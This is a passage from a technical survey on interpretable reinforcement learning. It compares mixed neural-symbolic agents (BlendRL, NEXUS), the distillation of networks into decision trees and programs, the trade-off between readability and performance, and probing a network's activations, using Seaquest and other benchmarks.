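| Network | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rules | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mixture | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

"Up" wins by 0.48 to 0.44. If the rules favour it because oxygen is low, the submarine's need for air is a real cause of the action but only part of the reason for it. The rules supplied 0.36 of the 0.48. The network supplied the other 0.12, without which "up" would have lost to "fire", and nobody can read off why the network gave "up" 0.2 rather than 0. The outcome also depends on $\beta$, since "fire" would have won with any value above about 0.63.

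BlendRL draws its action at random from the mixture, so this agent would go up 48% of the time and fire 44% of the time. Shindo and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the part with the larger share decides alone. Here the network has the larger share, so the submarine would most likely fire. This version avoids mixed reasons, but a person can read the reason only when the rules make the decision.

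### Who is in control when a shark is close

A second set of rules can determine $\beta$, which makes the division of control readable too. In one trained Seaquest agent, these rules had the following weights:

| Condition | Gives control to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is close | network | 0.98 |
| A missile is close | network | 0.74 |
| Six divers are aboard | rules | 1.00 |
| Oxygen is low | rules | 0.02 |
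| A diver is visible | rules | 0.02 |

In the earlier example, the submarine is low on oxygen, a shark is closing in, and a second diver is waiting above. Because the shark is close, the network would get most of the control, and the low oxygen would hardly count. "The network took over because an enemy was close" would faithfully explain why the network was in control, but not why it moved the submarine up.

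The logical policy keeps producing explanations even when it has little control over the agent's action. Shindo and colleagues found that at such moments the explanations still seemed solid but could omit the most important object, such as a monkey right next to the player in Kangaroo. The network's saliency map was noisy but highlighted relevant objects. Someone who saw only the logical explanation would get a clear account of a policy that had barely influenced the action.

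The agent's reliance on its rules also changed during training. In Seaquest, it relied mainly on them at first, when it met few enemies. As it got further and met more enemies, the game became harder and it relied more on the network, so a smaller share of its decisions was readable. This is what we would expect if Glanois and colleagues are right.

The combination plays much better than either part alone. BlendRL scored 4,204 in Seaquest, compared with 837 for a purely neural agent, and 12,619 in Kangaroo, compared with 790. Agents that used a neural network instead of readable rules to set $\beta$ earned less than half as much reward in both games.

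An agent can score highly without doing what its rules suggest. In Shindo and colleagues' tests of GRAIL, the top-scoring Seaquest agent was a BlendRL agent that never rescued all six divers, even though its rules include the goal of bringing a full load of divers to the surface.

### Rules that choose among skills

In BlendRL, the network learns whatever way of earning the game's reward training happens to favour. Hierarchical reinforcement learning can give it a more specific purpose. A high-level policy chooses among skills, each trained for one subgoal. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a skill, usually called an option, as a condition for starting, a lower-level policy that picks the actions, and a condition for stopping.

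Agents can discover skills by themselves, but the skills often overlap, or the agent ends up using only one of them. It may then be impossible to say what each skill is for. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, suggests further research on choosing subgoals by criteria that people can understand.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, avoid this problem by defining the skills in advance. Their system, NEXUS, receives an object-centric state directly from the game. For the Atari games, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the game's manual and a description of this state. It proposed skills, a reward for each skill, and rules for choosing among them. The researchers then revised these proposals, and for Seaquest they reduced four skills to three:

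| Skill | What earns reward in the final version |
|---|---|
| Fight enemies | +1 when the score rises, −1 when the agent loses a life |
| Rescue divers | an increase in the number of divers collected |
| Surface | +0.1 when the oxygen tank refills |

Each skill has its own Q-function, and all the Q-functions learn from the same experience. If the submarine picks up a diver by accident while fighting a shark, the rescue skill learns from it too. NEXUS chooses a skill at every step, so no skill has to run to completion. It then takes the action with the highest value under that skill's Q-function.

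NEXUS comes in three versions. In the neural version, another Q-function, trained on the game's own reward, selects the skill, so a person can see which skill is active but not why. In the symbolic version, fixed rules select the skill. In the mixed version, rules determine which skills are allowed, and a Q-function chooses among them.

### Tracing a choice to one rule

The symbolic version of NEXUS uses four rules in Seaquest. The program checks them in order and stops at the first one that holds:

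| Skill | Condition in the program | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | oxygen below 10, or six divers aboard | – |
| Fight enemies | an enemy within 40 pixels | enough oxygen, fewer than six divers |
| Rescue divers | a diver is available | enough oxygen, fewer than six divers, no enemy close |
| Fight enemies | none | enough oxygen, fewer than six divers, no enemy close, no diver available |

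If $A_i$ is the set of states in which rule $i$ applies, Emunds and colleagues require that no two of these sets overlap:

$$A_i \cap A_j = \varnothing \quad\text{for all } i \neq j$$

Exactly one rule then applies in any state, so a person can trace the choice of skill to that rule without comparing weights. There is not always a single reason for the choice, though, since the first rule covers both a shortage of air and a full load of divers.

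The conditions are separate only if the reader includes those in the last column, which the program leaves implicit. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec identified this weakness of ordered rules in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. A rule far down the list may look simple, but it applies only when every earlier rule has failed. In their comparison, people answered questions about rules that apply independently 17% more accurately and 22% faster than questions about ordered lists. But independent rules can overlap, and then the model needs a way to break the tie, which the researchers note makes it less interpretable. With only four rules in Seaquest, the implicit conditions are a small burden, but they would grow with every added skill.

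These rules faithfully explain the agent's choice of skill because the agent uses them to make it. But GPT-4o drafted the rules, and the researchers reordered them and set the thresholds. The rules therefore show how the designers thought the game should be played, and only the skills reflect what the agent learned from experience.

### When the rules allow several skills

A fixed order can be too crude when a shark is close and oxygen is low at the same time. The mixed version of NEXUS therefore lets conditions overlap. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or all six divers are aboard. If $\Pi_t$ is the set of skills allowed at step $t$, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated return:

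$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi_n \in \Pi_t} Q_{\text{meta}}(s_t, \pi_n)$$

This choice no longer traces back to one rule. In one frame, the agent chose to fight when an enemy was close and a diver was available. Emunds and colleagues suggest it did so because the diver was near the enemy. This guess is plausible, but the rules can't confirm it, and observers make the same kind of guess about attention maps.

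The network makes the final choice most of the time. In Seaquest, the rescue skill was active in about 20% of all steps, or 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules therefore allowed it in about two thirds of all steps, and each time the agent could also have chosen to fight. When the researchers replaced the Q-function's choice with a random pick among the allowed skills, kept for at least 20 steps, performance dropped clearly, especially in Seaquest. In this version, the rules explain which options the agent had but not how it chose among them, and much of its success depends on that choice.

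### How well NEXUS plays

Emunds and colleagues trained each version six times on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They then removed all threats from the two Atari games and tested the agents without retraining them. The table includes an ordinary network that learns by the same method but has no skills.

| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | No enemies: score | No enemies: divers | Kangaroo: level completed | No threats: level completed |
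|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

Percentages above 100 presumably mean that the agent went on to another level. For some of the averages, results differed widely between training runs. BlendRL's score without enemies, for example, has a standard deviation of more than 29,000.

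Removing the enemies from Seaquest also tests the readable rules. When no enemy is nearby, the symbolic rules send the submarine to fetch divers and bring them to the surface, and with the enemies removed it collected more than three times as many divers as before. The neural version has the same three skills but scored nothing, so the rules made a difference. In Kangaroo, however, the symbolic version did worse when the threats were removed.

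The skills themselves also contribute to NEXUS's performance. Emunds and colleagues trained single networks on the same skill rewards, and in one case the symbolic rules decided which reward applied at each step. All the single networks performed much worse than NEXUS overall because they learned some of the behaviours but couldn't coordinate them.

NUDGE and BlendRL did better than NEXUS in Kangaroo, and BlendRL collected more divers in Seaquest. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of the two systems' success in the simplified games to detailed handwritten rules, such as one for when to fire at an enemy at the same depth. NEXUS needs far fewer rules but does not explain individual actions.

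In Crafter, the most complex of the three environments, NEXUS learned all five of its skills, including gathering resources, crafting tools and fighting, while the ordinary network concentrated on some of them. Performance held steady or improved when the researchers removed the need to drink. However, they wrote the skill rewards for this game by hand and did not measure how complex NEXUS's high-level rules there were.

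### Counting the checks behind a decision

For Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues used average decision path length to measure how much work it takes to follow the rules. Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced this measure in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) to estimate simulatability. It is the number of yes-or-no tests a decision tree applies to each example, averaged over a dataset. A tree with a few long branches can still have a low average if most examples take short ones.

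Emunds and colleagues instead average over the possible paths through the rules, however often the agent takes each path. If $C_k$ is the number of checks on path $k$ and there are $K$ paths, the measure is:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

The four symbolic rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, for an average of 3. NUDGE has 16 rules, and a person who reads them from the top has to reject every earlier rule before reaching the one that applies. This takes between 1 and 46 checks depending on the rule, for an average of 23.56 (377/16).

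| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

Weighting every path equally makes little difference for NEXUS. If the symbolic version used its skills as often as the mixed version does, the average would be between 3.1 and 3.9 checks. The figure for NUDGE is probably too low, because NUDGE doesn't stop at the first rule that holds. It combines the values of all its rules, so working out its action by hand would require all 46 conditions and the weights.

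A more serious problem is that working through NUDGE's rules gives an action, such as firing to the left, while working through NEXUS's rules gives only a skill. Finding the action would then require calculating the skill's neural network, which has three layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone need 8,192 multiplications, which would take about 23 hours at ten seconds each. The measure also leaves out the Q-function that makes the mixed version's final choice, so it ranks that version as the simplest even though its choices are harder to explain than the symbolic version's.

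Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their figures cover only the symbolic layer, and they claim to explain why NEXUS selects a skill and what the skill is for, but not how the skill chooses actions. They did not test whether people understand the agents better. They also assumed that the agent receives a correct list of objects. When they made 10% of detections fail and added small errors to the objects' attributes, all the methods performed much worse in Seaquest, although the drop was much smaller for NEXUS if it had also trained with such errors.

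### Does a goal explain an action?

The submarine in the running example has 12 units of oxygen left. NEXUS counts oxygen as low only below 10, so if the shark is within 40 pixels, the symbolic version selects "fight enemies". The submarine then goes up. Someone who reads the rules can tell that the agent chose neither to surface for air nor to fetch the diver, which an onlooker could not have known from the picture.

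It is less clear why the submarine is moving. It may be getting into position to shoot another enemy or dodging the shark, because the researchers dropped the separate skill for avoiding obstacles and moved the penalty for dying into the fighting skill. Even the name "fighting skill" is only approximate, since the skill earns reward whenever the score rises, including when the submarine delivers divers to the surface.

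A goal explains an action better when few other actions would serve that goal. If the active skill is "surface" and the water above is clear, going up is almost the only sensible action, so the goal explains it well. "Fight enemies" has an equally clear purpose, but it is compatible with most of the 18 actions, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose one of them over another.

In everyday life, people usually accept a goal as an explanation. If a driver turned left to get to the hospital, few passengers would ask how the driver's arms moved. They can assume that the driver knows how to steer and would turn left only if the hospital were that way. This assumption is less safe for a trained skill. The reward shows what training encouraged, but the network may have learned to respond to something else that usually led to the reward, as the Pong agents did when they followed the opponent's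 paddle instead of the ball.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats predicting an agent's next action, its subgoal and its overall goal as three separate tests of an explanation. It adds that no objective method is known for determining an agent's "true" subgoal. NEXUS solves part of this problem by recording which skill was selected, but that record doesn't show whether the skill pursues its stated goal. A researcher could test this by keeping the rescue skill active, moving the diver, and checking whether the submarine follows. Emunds and colleagues measured how much reward each skill earned, which shows that the skills usually work but not which objects they respond to.

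Studies that gave people high-level explanations have had mixed results. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, participants who saw both hierarchical and flat explanations chose the hierarchical ones significantly more often, but neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do next. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an agent told its human partner which high-level choice it had just made. This helped people adapt to the agent faster, especially when they heard the message spoken. But the agent chose again at every step, so it could abandon the choice it had announced. NEXUS also chooses again at every step, so it may choose "rescue divers" and then "fight enemies" a moment later.

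An engineer who wants the submarine to surface earlier can raise the oxygen threshold from 10 to 16 without knowing how the surfacing skill works. If the submarine hits a shark on its way to a diver, the high-level rules show why it was fetching the diver, but the reason it steered into the shark may lie in the rescue skill's network.

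## Can a trained network be replaced by a readable tree or program?

In NEXUS, rules choose the skill but a neural network still chooses the action, so a reader can tell that the submarine was fetching a diver but not why it turned left. Policy distillation aims to make the choice of action readable too. It trains a simpler policy, the student, to copy a trained network, the expert. The student is usually a decision tree, a set of weighted sums or a short program. Researchers may use it to replace the network or to explain it, and a student that does one well may do the other badly.

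### How a tree learns from a network

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The expert plays many games while a program records each state and the action chosen. A standard algorithm then fits a tree to these records. It tries possible questions, such as whether oxygen is below 16, keeps the one that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this in each branch.

The student's small mistakes soon lead it to states that the expert never visited. If the tree surfaces slightly late, it may have two units of oxygen left, and the records contain no example of what to do then. An algorithm named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, therefore lets the student act as well:

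1. The expert plays, and the program records the states it visits.
2. The program looks up the expert's action for each recorded state.
3. It fits a tree to all the states and actions collected so far.
4. The tree plays, and the program records the states it reaches.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

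$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expert's expected return from its own action, and the second term is the return from the worst possible action. In open water, going up might return 31 and the worst action 30, so the weight is 1. With the tank almost empty, going up might still return 31 but the worst action only 2, so the weight is 29. VIPER samples its training examples in proportion to these weights, so it draws the second state 29 times as often, and the tree uses more of its questions to choose the right action in such states.

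Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that judging students by how often they agree with the expert can favour the worse one. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The expert walks left and, one step before the end, turns off to collect the largest reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A student that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turn-off but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the expert.

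The weights made a large difference in Pong. The expert played from images and had a perfect score of 21. The trees received a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle, such as their positions and speeds. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both questions and end points.

| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
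| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The perfect VIPER tree contains 384 questions, but no decision needs more than 16 of them, so a person could check one decision in a minute or two. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable, because people can't do the computations themselves. That objection is fair for the whole policy but too strong for a single decision. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for the scores they reach.

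### A tree that acts and a tree that explains

For a tree that replaces the network, only the score matters. For a tree that explains the network, what matters is how well the two match. Researchers usually measure this as fidelity, the share of test states $D$ in which the tree $\hat\pi$ and the network $\pi$ choose the same action:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

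A tree can match a network's actions with high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for them. If a shark is beside the submarine in the test frames exactly when the submarine is low on oxygen, a tree that splits on oxygen level can match every action of a network that responds only to sharks. Fidelity measures whether the actions match, so it cannot show whether they have the same cause unless the test states include cases where only one of the possible causes is present.

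Bastani and colleagues' work on a simplified Pong shows that a tree's value as a controller can differ from its value as an explanation of the network. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, then used a program to search for starting positions from which it would lose, and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, ran the search again, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. This is an excellent result for a controller, and such a proof would be very hard to get for a network. But the original network didn't make this mistake, so the unrepaired tree would have misdescribed the network's behavior in exactly the case an engineer would ask about.

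Agreement between the tree and the network is often far from complete. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 end points and a depth of 18 chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. Its choice was almost always among the network's three highest-ranked actions, which may be good enough for running a grid. But as an explanation of the network, it would give reasons for a different action from the network's in about one in five decisions. Larger trees can follow a network more closely, but they are harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

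Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured both agreement and score in two Atari games. Their method, which extends an earlier one named SILVER, starts from a network that condenses the screen into 16 numbers. It calculates how much each number contributed to the network's choice in many states, using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. It then sorts the states into one group per action and, for each pair of groups, finds a state about halfway between them. Finally, it looks up the network's action in each of these borderline states and fits a small tree or a formula to the results. Ms. Pacman has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so the tree or formula for that game was fitted to 36 states.

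A replacement's score did not always reflect how often it chose the same action as the network. A formula fitted to one network in Ms. Pacman chose the same action in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse. A tree fitted to a network in the game Road Runner chose the same action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly more than the network. The tree might be a reasonable replacement, but it would be a poor guide to what the network does, since it picks a different action almost half the time.

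A short path through one of Qian and Zhao's trees is also not necessarily understandable. In one Ms. Pacman decision, the tree checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, then selects action 7. Anyone can follow these steps in seconds, but they reveal nothing about ghosts or pellets. The features are 16 numbers that come from a network and have no known meaning, which Qian and Zhao list as a limitation. The tree is therefore simulatable but fails Lipton's test of decomposability.

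A student can also agree closely with an expert because the expert's behavior is trivial. *ReShap* (2026) fitted the same kinds of students in the same two games. The records from one of its three types of network contained only one action, so a tree with no questions would match them perfectly.

### Forty thousand students

Most studies distil a handful of networks into one kind of student, which makes it hard to tell whether trees are more readable than the alternatives. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 students of 15 classes in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The classes belong to four families: linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the inputs; ordinary decision trees; oblique trees, which can test a weighted sum of several inputs; and small neural networks. The researchers took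 their experts from a public collection of trained agents and varied the distillation method and the number of examples.

| Environments | Students | Average result of the best distillation method |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as balancing a pole on a cart | about 35,000 | almost always matched the expert |
| MuJoCo, a simulator of robots with joints | about 5,000 | clearly below the expert |
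| Atari games with object-centric states | about 400 | clearly below the expert |

Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the control tasks and the robots, probably because it doesn't train the student on its own mistakes. In the Atari games, the most successful method weighted states as VIPER does. Kohler and colleagues set a score for solving each environment, and no student reached it in Seaquest. Only about 1% of the students were for Atari games, so a better student may exist that the researchers did not try. Still, the agents already had a clean list of objects, so having to interpret pixels can't explain their failure.

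### Measuring readability with a clock

To compare the students' readability without asking thousands of people, Kohler and colleagues used two measurements, one for each of Lipton's senses of simulatability. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action as a proxy for the work a person would need to follow one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

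Raw measurements would be misleading, since software libraries calculate many multiplications at once and hide the steps from view. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain code that carries out one simple operation after another. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, one unfolded linear policy calculates three scores from the position $p$ and the velocity $v$:

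$$\begin{aligned} y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575\\ y_{\text{coast}} &= -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.63\\ y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

The policy chooses the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.02 to the right, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car accelerates to the right. At the same position and speed but moving left, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it accelerates to the left. The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up the swing. A person can find this strategy with six multiplications, which take about a minute by hand.

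Before unfolding, students of the same class had almost the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts user studies that found larger models harder to understand. After unfolding, the measurements reflected how much calculation each student performed.

These measurements are still only stand-ins for human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, whereas a person can see at a glance that 12 is below 16 but needs several seconds to multiply 22.592 by 0.02. Computing time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is to follow than a formula that runs equally fast. Neither measurement accounts for what the inputs mean, so a tree that tests "feature 12" would score the same as an equally large tree that tests oxygen.

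### Why no kind of policy is best everywhere

Kohler and colleagues found that no class of model offered the best balance of readability and score in every task. Small neural networks scored highest on the classic control tasks, and trees scored highest on the Atari games. On some tasks, a more readable model scored at least as high as a less readable one.

An ordinary decision tree tests one number at a time, which suits a rule such as "surface if oxygen is below 16" but is awkward for comparing two numbers. Suppose an agent playing Pong must determine whether the ball is above its paddle, and each can be at any of 16 heights. A tree that tests one height at a time needs 31 end points to get every case right. An oblique tree, which tests weighted sums of numbers, can subtract one height from the other and needs only one test. But weighted sums of many unlike quantities are harder to interpret,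 so a designer who uses them has fewer tests, each less clear.

Under favourable conditions, a very small tree can replace a trained network. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a pruned oblique tree with one question and two end points planned bridge maintenance about as well as a neural network. An agency could add its own legal requirements to the tree, such as starting repairs once more than 10% of an element is in the worst condition.

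The designer's choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of policy class. If the inputs already included the difference in height between ball and paddle, the ordinary tree in the Pong example would also need just one question.

### Trees that never had a teacher

A small tree trained to imitate a large network may use up its few splits copying details that hardly affect the score. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) call this an imitation gap, because the best small policy may behave quite differently from the best large one. Training the tree on reward instead avoids the problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with the same gradient methods that train networks, so no information is lost in a later conversion.

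Xiong and colleagues search for the tree instead. Their method, SPOT, starts with a tree and calculates the return from each state when the agent follows it. It then looks for the tree that would improve most on these values, and repeats. To avoid testing every possible tree, it divides them into groups, calculates the best score any tree in a group could have, and discards the group if that is lower than the score of a tree it has already found.

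They limited the trees to a depth of three, which allows seven questions and eight end points, and gave each method one hour. The table compares SPOT with OMDT, the method from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, on six of their nine problems. In the last column, SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The returns are normalised, and 1 is presumably the best return any policy could achieve.

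| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer administration | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| FireWire protocol | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network protocol | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Shared-channel protocol | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |

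The number of states evidently doesn't determine whether a small tree will do. Eight end points are almost enough for a wireless protocol with 6,825 states but far too few for tic-tac-toe, which has nine squares to play in, so the tree can't include every move. The results also depend on the search. SPOT with a head start did worse than OMDT on three of the nine problems. Its most striking improvement was on the FireWire protocol, where it found a far better tree of the same size that OMDT had missed.

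In the tiger problem, a tiger hunts a randomly moving antelope on a 5 by 5 grid. The tree covers all 625 states with eight rules, and a person can work out any move by answering three questions about the animals' positions. For example, if the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger closes the horizontal gap. Xiong and colleagues say that near the top edge the tiger blocks escape routes. That purpose is their interpretation, because the tree shows only which positions lead to which move. The move may simply be the one that had the highest average reward across all the positions under the same rule.

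SPOT needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them. Such a list exists for a 5 by 5 grid, but in Seaquest the positions of a few dozen objects combine into far too many states to list.

### Programs that drive and schedule

Programs can do things that trees can't, such as adding up recent readings or reusing a calculation. But there are so many possible programs that searching by reward alone rarely works. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained network to guide the search. People first write a template, called a sketch, that specifies what kinds of expression the program may contain. The search then tries variations of the current program, keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's, and runs it to collect new situations. It repeats these steps until the reward stops improving.

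In a test on a car-racing simulator, the search found a program for the accelerator that uses two of the 29 sensors. The program sets a target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. It then sets the accelerator from the gap between the current and target speeds, the sum of the last five gaps, and the latest change in engine speed. Engineers have used controllers of this form for decades, and the sketch specified this form for the search.

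On the two tracks used in training, the programs took 13% and 45% longer per lap than the networks. On four tracks not used in training, the networks crashed every time while the programs finished. The programs also performed much better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the network drove 21 metres before crashing and the program 1,976. The sketch probably explains much of this advantage, because it ruled out the jerky steering that the networks had learned.

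Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, did without the guiding network. Their system, ProRL, writes scheduling programs for factories where each job has to pass through several machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program picks one of five rules that factories already use, such as "take the job with the most work remaining", and the rule picks the next job. ProRL changes the program's structure at random, tunes its numbers, and keeps the best version. The arrangement resembles NEXUS, except that the lower level consists of simple rules instead of networks, so a reader can follow a decision through both levels.

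Programs could be at most four levels deep, and one published example has only two conditions. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network that picks rules | ProRL program | Best of the stronger neural schedulers | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
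| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The programs clearly outperformed a network that chose among the same five rules, so readability did not reduce performance when the task was to choose among rules. Neural schedulers that build or improve the schedule directly did better than the programs on the smaller problems, but not on the largest. Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, so these results are little evidence of how well one program would handle another factory.

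The conditions are less transparent than the rules. In the published example, the program chooses the job with the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

The five abbreviations stand for measures such as how evenly the machines are loaded ($LD$) and what share of them is free ($AM$). If all five are 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the condition holds. It would fail if $LD$ fell to 0.2, $AM$ rose to 0.8, or any one of the other three changed similarly. The formula is faithful and takes under a minute to calculate, but it doesn't identify one measure as the reason for the choice.

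More recently, researchers have had language models write the programs. In *Code to Control* (2026), such programs outscored networks trained for 100,000 steps on all six Atari games tested. They also outscored networks trained for 20 million steps on three of the games, including Space Invaders and Asterix. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) gives coding agents the environment's source code and lets them write a policy and improve it by testing. Names and comments can make this kind of code much easier to read than a fitted tree, although a comment may describe the code incorrectly.

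### What readability costs

Many researchers assume that a readable policy must perform worse. The cleanest way to find out is to make one policy gradually simpler and watch its score. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, did this on ten control tasks. They first distilled each network into a tree with at most 1,024 end points:

| Task | Network | Tree |
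|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swim | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft, on-off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Land a spacecraft, adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Run, simulated half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Replacing the network with a tree lost little or no score on simple tasks, but about half the score on the walking and running robots. The controller for these robots sets the force at several joints on a continuous scale, and a tree with a fixed number of end points can produce only a fixed set of combinations. Ringer and Tokic suspect that more end points would help. Bastani and colleagues' earlier tree for the half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes and kept 96% of its network's score, though that network scored only 4,189. A tree can look nearly perfect because the network it copies is mediocre, which may also be why a tree did better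 than its network at landing with on-off engines.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the agent uses each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, and tests the smaller tree. If the score has dropped too far, it restores some of them, since a branch that the agent rarely needs may prevent a crash. For the spacecraft with adjustable engines, cutting the tree from 1,024 end points to 32 lowered the score by only about an eighth, from 236 to 206. A tree with 126 end points scored lower, at 164, but this may be partly chance because scores varied widely between landings, with standard deviations of about 90 to 150. On most of the tasks, the score dropped sharply once the tree was smaller than a certain size.

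The assumption therefore holds for some tasks and not for others. Making a policy readable sacrifices little performance when a few well-chosen quantities determine the right action, as in scheduling or balancing a pole, and can even improve performance when a simpler policy copes better with new situations. It sacrifices much more when many joints or objects matter at once. Glanois and colleagues had these environments in mind, and the distilled students' failure in Seaquest fits their view. In such environments, a tree may become too long to read or perform too poorly to be worth reading. Even then, a tree that picks one action per end point shows unambiguously which conditions led to each action.

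## Can an agent's decisions be read from inside its network?

A decision tree can copy a network's actions without reproducing how the network chose them, because distillation uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Between input and output, the network computes thousands or millions of numbers, called activations, which change with every input. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Success would weaken the case for relational, logical and attention-based designs, because researchers could trace decisions through an ordinary network instead of building one to be readable.

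### Probes and interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Seaquest network keeps track of oxygen. The researcher can record its activations in thousands of frames, label each frame "low" or "not low", and train a probe, a simple model that predicts the label from the activations. Most probes are linear. If $g$ is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$ and computes a score:

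$$l_k = w_k \cdot g = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, g_i$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score.

An accurate probe may have computed the answer itself from activations that are little more than a copy of the screen. Researchers check this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, to see whether it does much worse. Even if it does, the original probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. In the submarine example, the shark policy ignores oxygen, but a network that follows it still receives the gauge as part of the picture, and its activations may preserve the reading. A probe could then read the oxygen level perfectly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude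 from the presence of information in a network.

Finding out whether the network uses the information takes an intervention on the activations. One method is to add the probe's own weights to them, which raises the score for label $k$:

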